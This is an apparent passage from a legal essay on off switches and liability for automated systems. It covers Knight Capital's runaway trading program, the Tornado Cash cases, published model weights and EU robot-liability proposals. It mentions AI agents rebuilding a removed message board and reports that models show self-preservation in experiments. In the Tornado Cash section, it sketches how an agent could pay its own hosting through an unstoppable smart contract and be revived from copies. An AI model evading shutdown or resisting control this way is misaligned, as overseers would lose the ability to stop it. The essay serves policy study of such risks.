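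A renewable licence would weaken the argument that the chipmaker had only failed to act. The system would stop unless the chipmaker issued a new key, whereas a system with an ordinary off switch keeps running if the chipmaker does nothing. A chipmaker that renewed the licence after learning that the chips were running a hacking agent would have acted to keep the agent running. If the company's computers renewed licences automatically, a court would probably ask whether anyone there knew enough to withhold the renewal.

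Charging for each renewal would also bring the chipmaker closer to meeting the copyright test, since it could stop the customer and would earn continuing income from the customer's activity. The Digital Services Act would probably still not apply, because issuing licence keys is not storing a customer's files. If a regulator issued the keys, responsibility for a bad renewal would mostly move to the government, which is much harder to sue.

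### Whether liability discourages off switches

Holding suppliers liable because they can disconnect a customer gives them a reason to avoid having that ability. Music piracy offers some evidence for this. Napster, an early file-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs and could block individual users. In 2001 an appeals court held that it was probably liable because it had failed to police them. Grokster's software worked without a central index under the company's control, and in 2004 the same court held that its makers could not supervise their users. The Supreme Court later ruled against the makers because they had encouraged piracy, but said that failing to add filters would not have made them liable by itself.

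Defamation law created a similar problem. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for the online service CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums. Four years later, a New York judge held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable as a publisher, partly because it screened its users' messages. In 1996 Congress removed this disincentive to screening with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Under the Digital Services Act, a host similarly does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material.

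The effect depends on how the liability rule treats a supplier without a switch. In a hypothetical example, a customer's AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A switch would cost the supplier $400,000 a year to maintain. Staff would use it in time in four emergencies out of five, preventing all the harm in those cases. On average, the switch would prevent $800,000 of harm a year, twice its cost.

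| When the supplier is liable | Average yearly cost without a switch | Average yearly cost with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $400,000 |
| If it has a switch and fails to use it in time | $0 | $600,000 |
| If it has no switch, or fails to use one in time | $1 million | $600,000 |
| If it has no switch, or has no reasonable policy for using one | $1 million | $400,000 |

If only suppliers with a switch can be liable, the risk of liability discourages suppliers from building one. Complete immunity also gives them no reason to build one. Making suppliers liable for lacking a switch gives them that reason, and protecting those with a sensible policy from liability strengthens it by lowering the cost of having a switch.

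American copyright law used to have something like this last arrangement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet providers that carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not use this protection because of an earlier court decision. Sotomayor objected that the majority had left providers no reason to earn it, since they no longer face liability for merely supplying a connection. Cox's lawyer had conceded in court that the protection would no longer do anything. The majority replied that Congress had created a defence and not a duty. The majority may have read the statute correctly, but providers now have less reason to disconnect anyone.

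Liability seems less likely than feared to stop cloud companies and utilities from building off switches, because both need to be able to disconnect customers who don't pay, as Cox did hundreds of thousands of times. Some software companies even sell such switches. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets a business halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

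Liability is more likely to discourage these suppliers from finding out what their customers are doing if it applies only to actual knowledge, because a cloud company could then avoid it by leaving warnings unread. Treating a clear notice as knowledge, as the Digital Services Act does, makes ignoring warnings less useful. A negligence rule can go further and cover what a careful company would have noticed.

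Unlike cloud companies and utilities, chipmakers have no bills to collect after a sale, so they have no ordinary business need for an off switch. Making them liable for failing to use one would give them another reason not to build it, on top of the risk of losing foreign customers. Courts would be slow to call a chip defective for lacking a feature that no competitor offers. If governments want chips that need a renewed license to keep working, they will probably have to require every manufacturer to build them, and decide in the same law who may refuse a renewal and who pays when a refusal is a mistake.

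## Knight Capital's trading program that could not be stopped in time

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program ran on Knight's own servers, so the firm did not need outside help to stop it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, later fined Knight for lacking adequate controls over the program. The law requires brokers to have ways to catch and block their software's mistakes, but it has not placed this duty on most companies that use AI agents.

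### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, traces the accident to Power Peg, an old function in this router.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

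In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but those sent to the eighth activated Power Peg.

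Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning and kept trading on each one long after filling it. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 per order. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

### What each minute cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the losses had built up at a steady rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

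Knight's losses probably varied from minute to minute. They depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions, which its own trading had moved. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over ten percent. Power Peg also spread to more servers during the morning, so the first five minutes may have cost less than the average.

Stopping the program would not have reversed the trades it had already made. If Knight had stopped it after five minutes, and the positions had built up at an even rate, the firm would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions and would have had to make more trades to close them.

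### Why nobody turned the servers off

The SEC's order gives no single reason why Knight's staff did not disconnect the router, but it describes several things that made the decision difficult.

Knight's staff missed an early warning. From about 8:01 that morning, one of the firm's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

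Once the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to an order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, sent no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limits. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second.

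Knight also had no procedure for this kind of emergency. It left the problem to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted customer orders that the other seven servers were handling properly, and an engineer without instructions may well have hesitated.

The team then removed the new code from those seven servers, although it was working. This left Power Peg to handle the incoming orders on those servers too. It was presumably sensible to suspect the new code, since the trouble had begun on the day it went into use. But if the team had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess about the cause would have done no further damage.

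One of Knight's trading groups had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar safeguard.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC fined Knight under the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in November 2010 and which applied to Knight from July 2011. The rule covers brokers that can send their own or their customers' orders directly to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires such a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take it over a preset financial limit, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) normally requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls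 comply with the rule.

Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router. A program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have detected that 212 had turned into millions. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no firm-wide financial limit that would stop orders automatically, no second person to check new code, and no clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The case was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

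Nobody at Knight meant to make the trades, but that was no defence. The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule "willfully", which in securities law means only that someone knew what they were doing, not that they knew it broke a rule. In March 2012 the chief executive had signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

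But the rule does not impose strict liability, so a broker whose sensible, well-tested controls failed unforeseeably could argue that they had been reasonably designed. Courts ask a similar question in negligence cases, but the regulator does not have to wait for an injury or prove that anyone reacted too slowly. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the accident. For the bookkeeper who was slow to stop her agent, a similar rule would have made the missing safeguard a violation before the agent deleted anything.

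Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only an exact repeat of the error.

Knight paid $12 million, about what its trading had lost every 70 seconds on average, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge decided how much the rule requires. The rule does not mention disconnecting a system. The SEC derived that requirement from the broker's general duty to manage the risks of its market access, and another firm might have contested that interpretation.

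The accident cost Knight far more than the fine. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reported that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and that its rival Getco, which later merged with it, helped to bail it out. Some other investors who traded the affected stocks that morning got worse prices than they should have, and others got better ones. The fine went to the US Treasury and compensated none of them.

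Exchanges still enforce the rule, including against firms whose controls are too loose. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes a case over control weaknesses that lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. In what appears to be the same case, FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that one control let some orders stray 5 percent from a reference price, although the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3 percent.

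### The European kill functionality

European law explicitly requires an off switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets. A firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately some or all of its waiting orders on any exchange in an emergency. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest. Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

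The firm decides who operates the switch, but its compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must either have access to it or be able at any time to contact someone who does. The decision to use it therefore does not rest only with traders, who may be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of one physical button. A single decision by the firm must still be able to withdraw all the orders at once.

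Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because Power Peg's orders were being filled and the router kept sending more. Other parts of the same regulation address Knight's failure more directly.

| European requirement | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|
| Cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Small, unless staff also stopped the router |
| Disable a trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on | Large, because Power Peg repeated the same order thousands of times |
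| Produce alerts within five seconds of the event | Staff would have heard of the problem without having to watch a screen |
| Have a plan for shutting systems down and test it every year | Engineers would have known when to disconnect the router |

ESMA says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that firms should check the running total of the smaller orders against the customer's original order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Knight's Power Peg program had lost this check in 2005. The briefing is non-binding guidance.

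A firm cannot pass these duties to the company that wrote its software. ESMA expects contracts to let the firm suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that lets clients trade through its connection must be able to stop their orders too. These rules are much stricter than American law on internet providers, under which Cox could keep serving subscribers it knew were pirating music.

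### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The Knight case shows that a legislature or regulator can require the user of an automatic program to keep a working way to stop it, and hold the user responsible for not having one. H.R. 9917 would put a similar duty on large AI developers, but the trading rules put it on the firm whose program acts in the market, whoever wrote the software. Under the trading rules, Knight was at fault partly because its staff had no instructions about when to stop the program. H.R. 9917 would not require such instructions.

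The case is also evidence against relying on self-interest to get people to build automatic stops. Knight stood to lose its own money if the router failed, and it still had no automatic stop. Someone whose agent is more likely to harm strangers than to harm them has even less reason to build one.

The same trading rules already apply when AI makes the decisions. ESMA says that some firms use generative AI and other advanced methods to choose trades, often with no person involved, and that they should allow for this when setting their limits. In the United States, FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, warns in *GenAI* that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them. But it says only that firms "may wish to consider" ways to restrict them, and its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds no new requirements. A broker whose agent sends orders to an exchange must therefore follow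 the detailed Market Access Rule, while a broker whose agent answers customers' emails falls mainly under general duties such as supervision.

The comparison is weaker outside finance. Knight was a registered broker, so the SEC knew whom to charge, and the firm could not trade without accepting the rules. Anyone can run an AI agent at home, and Scott Shambaugh could not find out who had started the one that attacked him. Knight's program also ran on one company's eight known servers, whereas an agent is often spread across several companies' systems.

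Trades are also unusually easy to check. Every order has a price and a size and passes through a connection where software can inspect it first, so a firm can set a numerical limit that separates normal trading from an obvious fault. Nobody can set such a limit to determine whether a blog post is defamatory or a piece of code is an attack. Limits would work better for agents that make payments or delete files. For example, a bank could cap what an agent spends in an hour and freeze its card when it reaches the cap.

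Power Peg repeated one mistake and would have kept repeating it until someone disconnected the router, but it did nothing to get around the people trying to stop it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, and an agent that reached a spending cap might open a second account.

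## Tornado Cash, software that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its makers deliberately gave up their power to change or stop it in May 2020, whereas Knight Capital's engineers could have ended their accident by disconnecting one router. Thieves, including a North Korean hacking group, then used Tornado Cash to launder more than a billion dollars. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its makers to prison. Six months later, an American appeals court held that the government could not impose sanctions on the unstoppable part of the program, because nobody could own it.

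### How the program hides money

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. This is a public record of transactions, and thousands of independent computers each keep an identical copy of it. Anyone can see how much money each address, or account, has sent to every other. Someone who finds out who owns an address can trace years of that person's payments.

A smart contract is a program stored at its own address on the blockchain. It does nothing until somebody sends it money or an instruction, then runs automatically. The computers in the network all run the same code and check that they agree on the result, so if a thousand of them lose power, the rest keep the contract running.

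The main contracts in Tornado Cash are pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size: 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, Ethereum's currency. A user who deposits 100 ether keeps a secret code called a note. To withdraw, the user sends the pool a mathematical proof that they hold an unused note, without revealing which one, and the pool pays 100 ether to a new address. An observer can easily connect the two addresses if only one person has used the pool, but if a thousand people have, any of them might own the new address.

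The user also has to pay an Ethereum network fee for the withdrawal, and sending money to the new address to cover it could reveal the connection. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee and deducting it from the withdrawal.

Some people had lawful reasons to use Tornado Cash. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) described a man who used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers, and another who began using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address.

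### How the makers gave up control

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov led development of Tornado Cash, which launched in August 2019. At first, each pool recorded the address of an operator, who could replace the part that checked the proofs. In 2020 the team held a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people contributed random numbers to the cryptography. Nobody could then forge a proof unless all the contributors had conspired. The team also set the operator's address to zero, an address for which no one has a key. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools.

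The makers still controlled other parts. They ran a website that made the pools easy to use, and they wrote the software for relayers. In December 2020 they handed formal control of the project to the holders of a new token, TORN, who could vote on these parts but not on the pools.

When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, GitHub removed the project's accounts and the project's main website went offline. The pools kept working for anyone who could send them instructions another way.

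The people who run Ethereum's computers could switch off Tornado Cash if enough of them acted together. The network adds a block of transactions about every twelve seconds, and a randomly chosen operator decides what goes into each one. After the sanctions, many operators left out transactions involving Tornado Cash. But if four in five operators refuse a transaction, it still gets in after five blocks on average, or about a minute. To shut the pools, a large majority would have to either reject other operators' blocks containing these transactions or install new software that disabled the contracts.

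Most of them did something similar in 2016, when they adopted new software to reverse a theft of roughly $50 million from an investment fund. A minority kept using the old version, which still exists. A collective off switch for Tornado Cash was therefore possible, but no court or official could order it by writing to one company.

### Van Loon v. Treasury

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury used this power against Tornado Cash because the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group already under sanctions, had laundered stolen money there. In its final form, the order listed 53 Ethereum addresses and barred Americans from dealing with them. Six users, including Joseph Van Loon, sued. A district judge ruled for the Treasury without a trial, but on 26 November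 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the users.

Willett, writing for three judges, began with the word "property", which the Act does not define. Going by dictionaries from the time, he took it to mean something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, and one of its most essential parts is the right to exclude others. But nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. Even with the sanctions in force, the Lazarus Group could withdraw its money. The unchangeable contracts were therefore not property, and the Treasury had no power to block them.

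The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a person who uses a pool deals only with software. The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to every passer-by on its owner's behalf. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can turn it off, but the makers of Tornado Cash could not "unplug" the pools. He thought the pools were not services either, because a service involves human effort and they were only tools.

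The ruling covers only the contracts that nobody could change, of which the Treasury had listed at least twenty. Willett accepted that people could own changeable contracts in some sense, because the developers could disconnect them. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could list, or whether it had an "interest" in the pools. He acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law had real disadvantages, and said Congress would have to deal with them.

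His argument moves rather quickly from the right to exclude people to the ability to exclude them. A farmer who cannot keep walkers off a remote field still owns it and can sue them. The users' best answer is that nobody claimed even a legal right to keep others out of the pools, since the makers had published the code and invited everyone to use it. That answer would not help a company whose AI system had escaped, because the company would have lost control by accident and would probably still claim to own the model.

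The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025 and told the district court that the case was over. The judge disagreed, ruled in April that the listing had been unlawful, and barred the department from enforcing it. The ruling protected only the contracts, so Semenov, one of the people who had made them, remained under sanctions in his own name.

The decision also gives developers a reason to give up the power to change their software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warned that a project that keeps the power to upgrade its contracts may expose them to sanctions, and pointed to legislation that requires some projects to keep that power. Napster's control over its index created the same problem in music piracy.

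### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, was tried for habitual money laundering. He argued that he had written a privacy tool, that criminals had misused it, and that he could not stop them. On 14 May 2024 the Court of East Brabant (2024) convicted him and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

The charge covered 535,809 ether from 36 thefts, worth about $1.2 billion. Counting smaller and less publicised thefts, the court put the total at $2.2 billion, almost 30 percent of all the ether people had deposited. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the court's summary in English, the largest sum came from the $625 million theft from the online game Axie Infinity. Almost $450 million of that went through the pools in about six weeks of April and May 2022, two years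 after the makers had given up control.

The judges held that Tornado Cash did the laundering itself each time it broke the link between a deposit and a withdrawal, and that its makers were responsible because it worked as they had designed it. The fact that it could not be stopped did not excuse them. The court called these properties "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers", as translated in heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*. It said Pertsev should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one.

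He could have done so in several ways. The team could have kept a key that paused new deposits, perhaps shared among several people so that no single thief or government could use it alone. More simply, the team could have left out the pool that took deposits of 100 ether. The Axie thieves needed at least 1,751 deposits of that size, or about 39 a day, to put in their 175,100 ether. If the largest pool had accepted only one ether at a time, they would have needed 175,100 deposits and paid a fee on each. Lawful users moving large sums would also have paid more, but a donor sending a few hundred dollars would hardly have noticed.

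Dutch law required the prosecution to prove intent, but it only had to show that Pertsev had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the money was criminal. The judges pointed to chats in which the three makers discussed the thefts, and to messages on Pertsev's phone from police and victims asking for help. The team had drafted a standard reply saying it could do nothing. Pertsev kept improving the program until his arrest in August 2022, and the TORN token gave him a financial interest in the program's use.

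The team had taken some precautions, but the judges considered them weak. One tool let users prove where their money had come from, but a thief would not use it. In April 2022 the website began refusing sanctioned addresses, though users could avoid the check by first moving the money to another address. Pertsev admitted he had known the check would not stop hackers.

Pertsev's lawyers also relied on a Dutch law protecting companies that carry or store other people's messages. Such a company escapes prosecution if it obeys a prosecutor's order to make criminal material inaccessible, and the lawyers argued that prosecutors should have sent Pertsev an order first. The court replied that he did not run a communications service, and that it was unclear what he could have made inaccessible. The defence was little help to him because it was designed for people who can shut off access on request,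 and he had given up his ability to switch the software off.

It is harder to say exactly what Pertsev did wrong, and when. He wrote most of the core code before the thefts, and the pools would have laundered the Axie money even if he had stopped working on the project in 2020. Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), a Dutch law firm's commentary, asked how specific a developer's knowledge of the crimes must be and how it must relate to what the developer did. The court relied on Pertsev's whole course of conduct, including his work on the relayers, which thieves used in at least two cases, so it is uncertain whether it would have convicted someone who published the same contracts and did nothing more.

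Pertsev appealed within days, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). He left prison in February 2025 with an electronic tag to prepare his case. His lawyers have asked for more information about the software that traced the stolen money, according to L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*. The appeal was still being discussed at Dutch Blockchain Week in 2026, where his lawyer, Judith de Boer, spoke on a panel. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* describes the panel and was published by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers of such software.

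### The trial of Roman Storm

Storm, who lives in the United States, went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The first two charges carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the third up to five.

Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla had rejected Storm's argument that a money transmitter must control its customers' money. Prosecutors had also dropped the part of the third charge about registering the business with the government. They still had to prove that Storm had conspired to transmit money he knew to be criminal. They concentrated on the website and the relayers, where the makers could have put up obstacles, so they did not need to show that he could have changed the pools.

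On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said the department would not approve new charges of that kind against developers whose software is truly decentralised and who have no custody or control of users' money. The policy did not undo Storm's conviction, and prosecutors later asked to retry him on the remaining charges. In August 2026 Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet decided Storm's motion for acquittal, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported.

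The American case is weaker support than the Dutch one for the idea that makers are legally responsible for software they can't stop. The jury convicted Storm on only one of three charges, Failla may still overturn that conviction, and the evidence concerned parts of the software that Storm could change. *Cox* also weighs against the idea, at least by analogy. More than two thirds of the ether in Tornado Cash had no known link to a theft, so a court applying *Cox*'s copyright test might well find a substantial lawful use. But that test does not govern money laundering, and prosecutors can rely on what Storm knew in ways that Sony could not against Cox.

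### AI agents on other people's machines

These cases involve three separate questions that the phrase "nobody controls it" conflates: whether anyone owns the running system, whether anyone can stop it, and whether the person who released it is liable.

| Running system | Who owns it | Who can stop it | Who may be liable for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash's pools | Nobody, according to the Fifth Circuit | No single person | The makers, according to the Dutch court |
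| An agent on a rented server, deployer unknown | The cloud company owns the server | The deployer, or the cloud company once it finds the account | The deployer, if anyone can identify them |
| A downloaded model on a home computer | The user owns the computer | The user, but not the developer | The developer, if publishing it was careless |
| An agent copied onto hijacked computers | Each victim owns a computer | Each victim, for one copy | Whoever launched it or carelessly let it out |

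It would be hard for an AI agent to become ownerless the way the pools did. Ethereum's computers all repeat every step of a smart contract, but a language model needs too much computation for thousands of machines to do the same. Each copy of the model therefore runs on particular chips, and whoever owns them can turn them off. In Shambaugh's case, the machine had an owner and a working switch, and only the owner's name was unknown. A judge who followed Willett would easily find that the machine was property.

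A model can also be split across many computers. Petals, a 2022 research project, ran a large language model on volunteers' computers, each of which held a few of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. If a model in ten parts runs on 30 computers, with three copies of each part, shutting down the three computers that hold the same part stops the model until someone replaces them, whereas shutting down three of Ethereum's computers has no effect. Such a network is still harder to stop than a server in one building, because the volunteers may live in many countries and not know what the model is doing for its users.

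The more likely combination is an ordinary agent that uses smart contracts. An agent on a rented server could keep its money in an unchangeable contract that pays the rent each month and accepts instructions only from the holder of a secret key. Turning off the server would stop the agent, but the money would stay in the contract. Anyone with a copy of the key, including another copy of the agent, could use that money to run the agent again. Courts could order the cloud company to refuse the payments, but an order directed at the contract itself would have no effect.

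If a person launched such an agent, the Dutch reasoning would apply to them fairly directly. They chose a design that they could not stop, so their inability to stop it would not excuse them. In a negligence case, the claimant would not need to prove the kind of knowledge on which Pertsev's conviction rested, only that a careful person would have foreseen the danger and kept a way to intervene. Launching the agent is also an act, so the rule on omissions would not protect the launcher. AB 316 would prevent a Californian defendant from blaming the agent's autonomy.

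### Published model weights

H.R. 9917 would leave a company free to publish a model's weights without an off switch. A company that does so gives up almost as much control as the makers of the Tornado Cash pools did. The copies are not ownerless, though, because the people who run them own the machines and the developer may keep rights under its licence.

Pertsev's conviction is a poor guide to what such a company would owe. He kept improving the service for years, earned money from its use and knew about particular crimes. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model usually sees none of the requests and earns nothing when someone runs a copy. The share of harmful use is probably also far below the 30 percent in the Dutch case. Someone who trained a model specifically to write ransomware and advertised it to criminals would be in a position much closer to Pertsev's.

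For a general model, negligence is the more likely claim, and it would depend largely on the decision to publish. Suppose a company finds in its own tests that a coding model can break into hospital systems, and publishes the weights anyway. Five thousand people download them in the first month. The police then warn the company that a gang is using the model, but the company leaves the weights up, and another 2,000 people download them.

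A hospital attacked with one of the first 5,000 copies would have to base its claim on the company's decision to publish, because the company could not have stopped that copy after the warning. A hospital attacked with one of the later 2,000 could also blame the company for continuing to supply the file. The company would answer that the gang could have found the same weights on another site, which would often be true for a popular model. It would also argue that the attackers' crime broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm. American courts sometimes accept that argument, but less readily when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. The hospital's best evidence on that point would be the company's test results.

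An American developer could also raise a free speech argument. Some appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to an AI model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. The argument would probably matter more against a law banning publication than against a claim for damages.

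The Dutch judges also thought Pertsev could have publicly explained the misuse, stopped promoting the program and reported the stolen money to the authorities. A developer that has published a model's weights can take similar steps even if it can't switch the model off. It can warn users, stop offering the weights for download, and help hospitals recognise attacks by studying the model it knows best. If it then publishes a more capable version with the same fault, it is making a new decision, and it knows more about the consequences than it did the first time.

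## European rules that tie liability to control

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm. Parliament recommended off switches for robots. It also suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" that pay for damage themselves. The EU has not taken up that idea. Its new product liability law, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective software and holds them responsible for longer if they can still update what they have sold.

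### Off switches and electronic persons

Ordinary liability rules depend on finding a person who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members worried that such a person would be harder to find as robots made more of their own decisions. They asked the Commission to consider either strict liability or a "risk management" approach, which would focus on whoever could reduce the risk and deal with its effects. Someone with an off switch can do that, so under this approach having the switch would be a reason to hold them liable.

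The resolution mentions off switches only in an annex, in a model licence under which designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The resolution was not binding, though CNN's *Killing the immortal* had described the proposal as "mandating" kill switches. Patrick Lin, who studies the ethics of new technology at California Polytechnic State University, told CNN that they were a "no-brainer" but that it was unclear who would control them.

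The Commission was to study electronic persons as one of several options, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The resolution stated that for the time being a human, not a robot, must be responsible.

A robot can pay for damage only if someone gives it money. Suppose a robot has a fund of €200,000 and causes injuries costing €1 million. If its owner's liability ends with the fund, the victims are €800,000 short, and the owner has less reason to switch the robot off. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against giving robots legal personhood. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars had already argued in a 2017 paper that people could use such personhood to escape their own liability.

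### Whether liability needs an off switch

Bryson also debated off switches with Mark Deem, then a lawyer at the firm Cooley, in London on 24 May 2017. The IET, an engineering institution, published a recording and a summary, *Do we need a kill switch?* (2017). According to the summary, Deem argued that questions of legal liability become impossible if people cannot switch the machine off. Bryson replied that AI is designed to work with humans, not against them, so it needs no emergency off button.

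That reply does not cover malfunctions. Knight Capital's engineers designed their router to fill customers' orders, but the firm still had to disconnect it.

Asaro had already raised Deem's concern in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), which described two functions of human control. It is a "kill switch" because a person at the controls can stop a technology before it goes too far, and a "policy lever" because the law can influence a machine through the people responsible for it. Asaro thought autonomous agents weaken both functions, since people are less able to predict and control them and a court cannot hold the agents themselves liable. He argued that justice requires giving the people who will be liable some means of managing the risk.

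Strict liability shows that Deem's claim is not literally true. A tiger's keeper has to pay even if nobody could have stopped the animal, because the liability comes from keeping a tiger. In the Dutch Tornado Cash case, being unable to stop the software was also no excuse.

Deem's claim is more convincing as a claim about blame. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems with autonomous systems. A "responsibility gap" exists when nobody had enough control to deserve moral blame for an accident. A "liability gap" exists when victims bear the loss because nobody else is required to. Strict liability can close the liability gap even if nobody is found to deserve blame.

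In practice, liability also compensates victims only up to the amount the defendant can pay. Suppose a company with €50 million in assets and insurance releases a system that does €1 million of damage a day. If the company switches the system off after three days, it can pay every victim in full. If nobody can switch it off, the money runs out after 50 days, and the bankrupt company cannot pay people harmed later, even if their claims are valid. Insurers would also be reluctant to cover a loss that nobody could stop.

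Asaro had other doubts about strict liability. Some researchers had suggested treating certain AI systems like wild animals and others like domesticated ones, but he asked how anyone would know that a system was tame and would stay that way. He also feared that large, uncertain costs would keep useful products off the market.

### Whether legal rights would prevent a shutdown

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in the *Guardian* on 30 December 2025 against giving AI systems legal rights. He said the leading models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments, and if they had rights, people might not be allowed to shut them down. He compared granting them legal status to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials.

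The strongest reply is that legal personhood does not have to include a right to keep running. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, yet a judge can order it dissolved. Parliament's electronic persons would have had to pay for damage, but the resolution did not propose a right to exist. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property and make contracts could make people safer, because a system with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate.

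A shutdown also doesn't have to be permanent. H.R. 9917, the American bill on off switches, would require a company to keep the model's weights after an emergency order so that the company could restart the model later. Someone who thinks an AI system has interests of its own could accept a pause more readily than the deletion of every copy.

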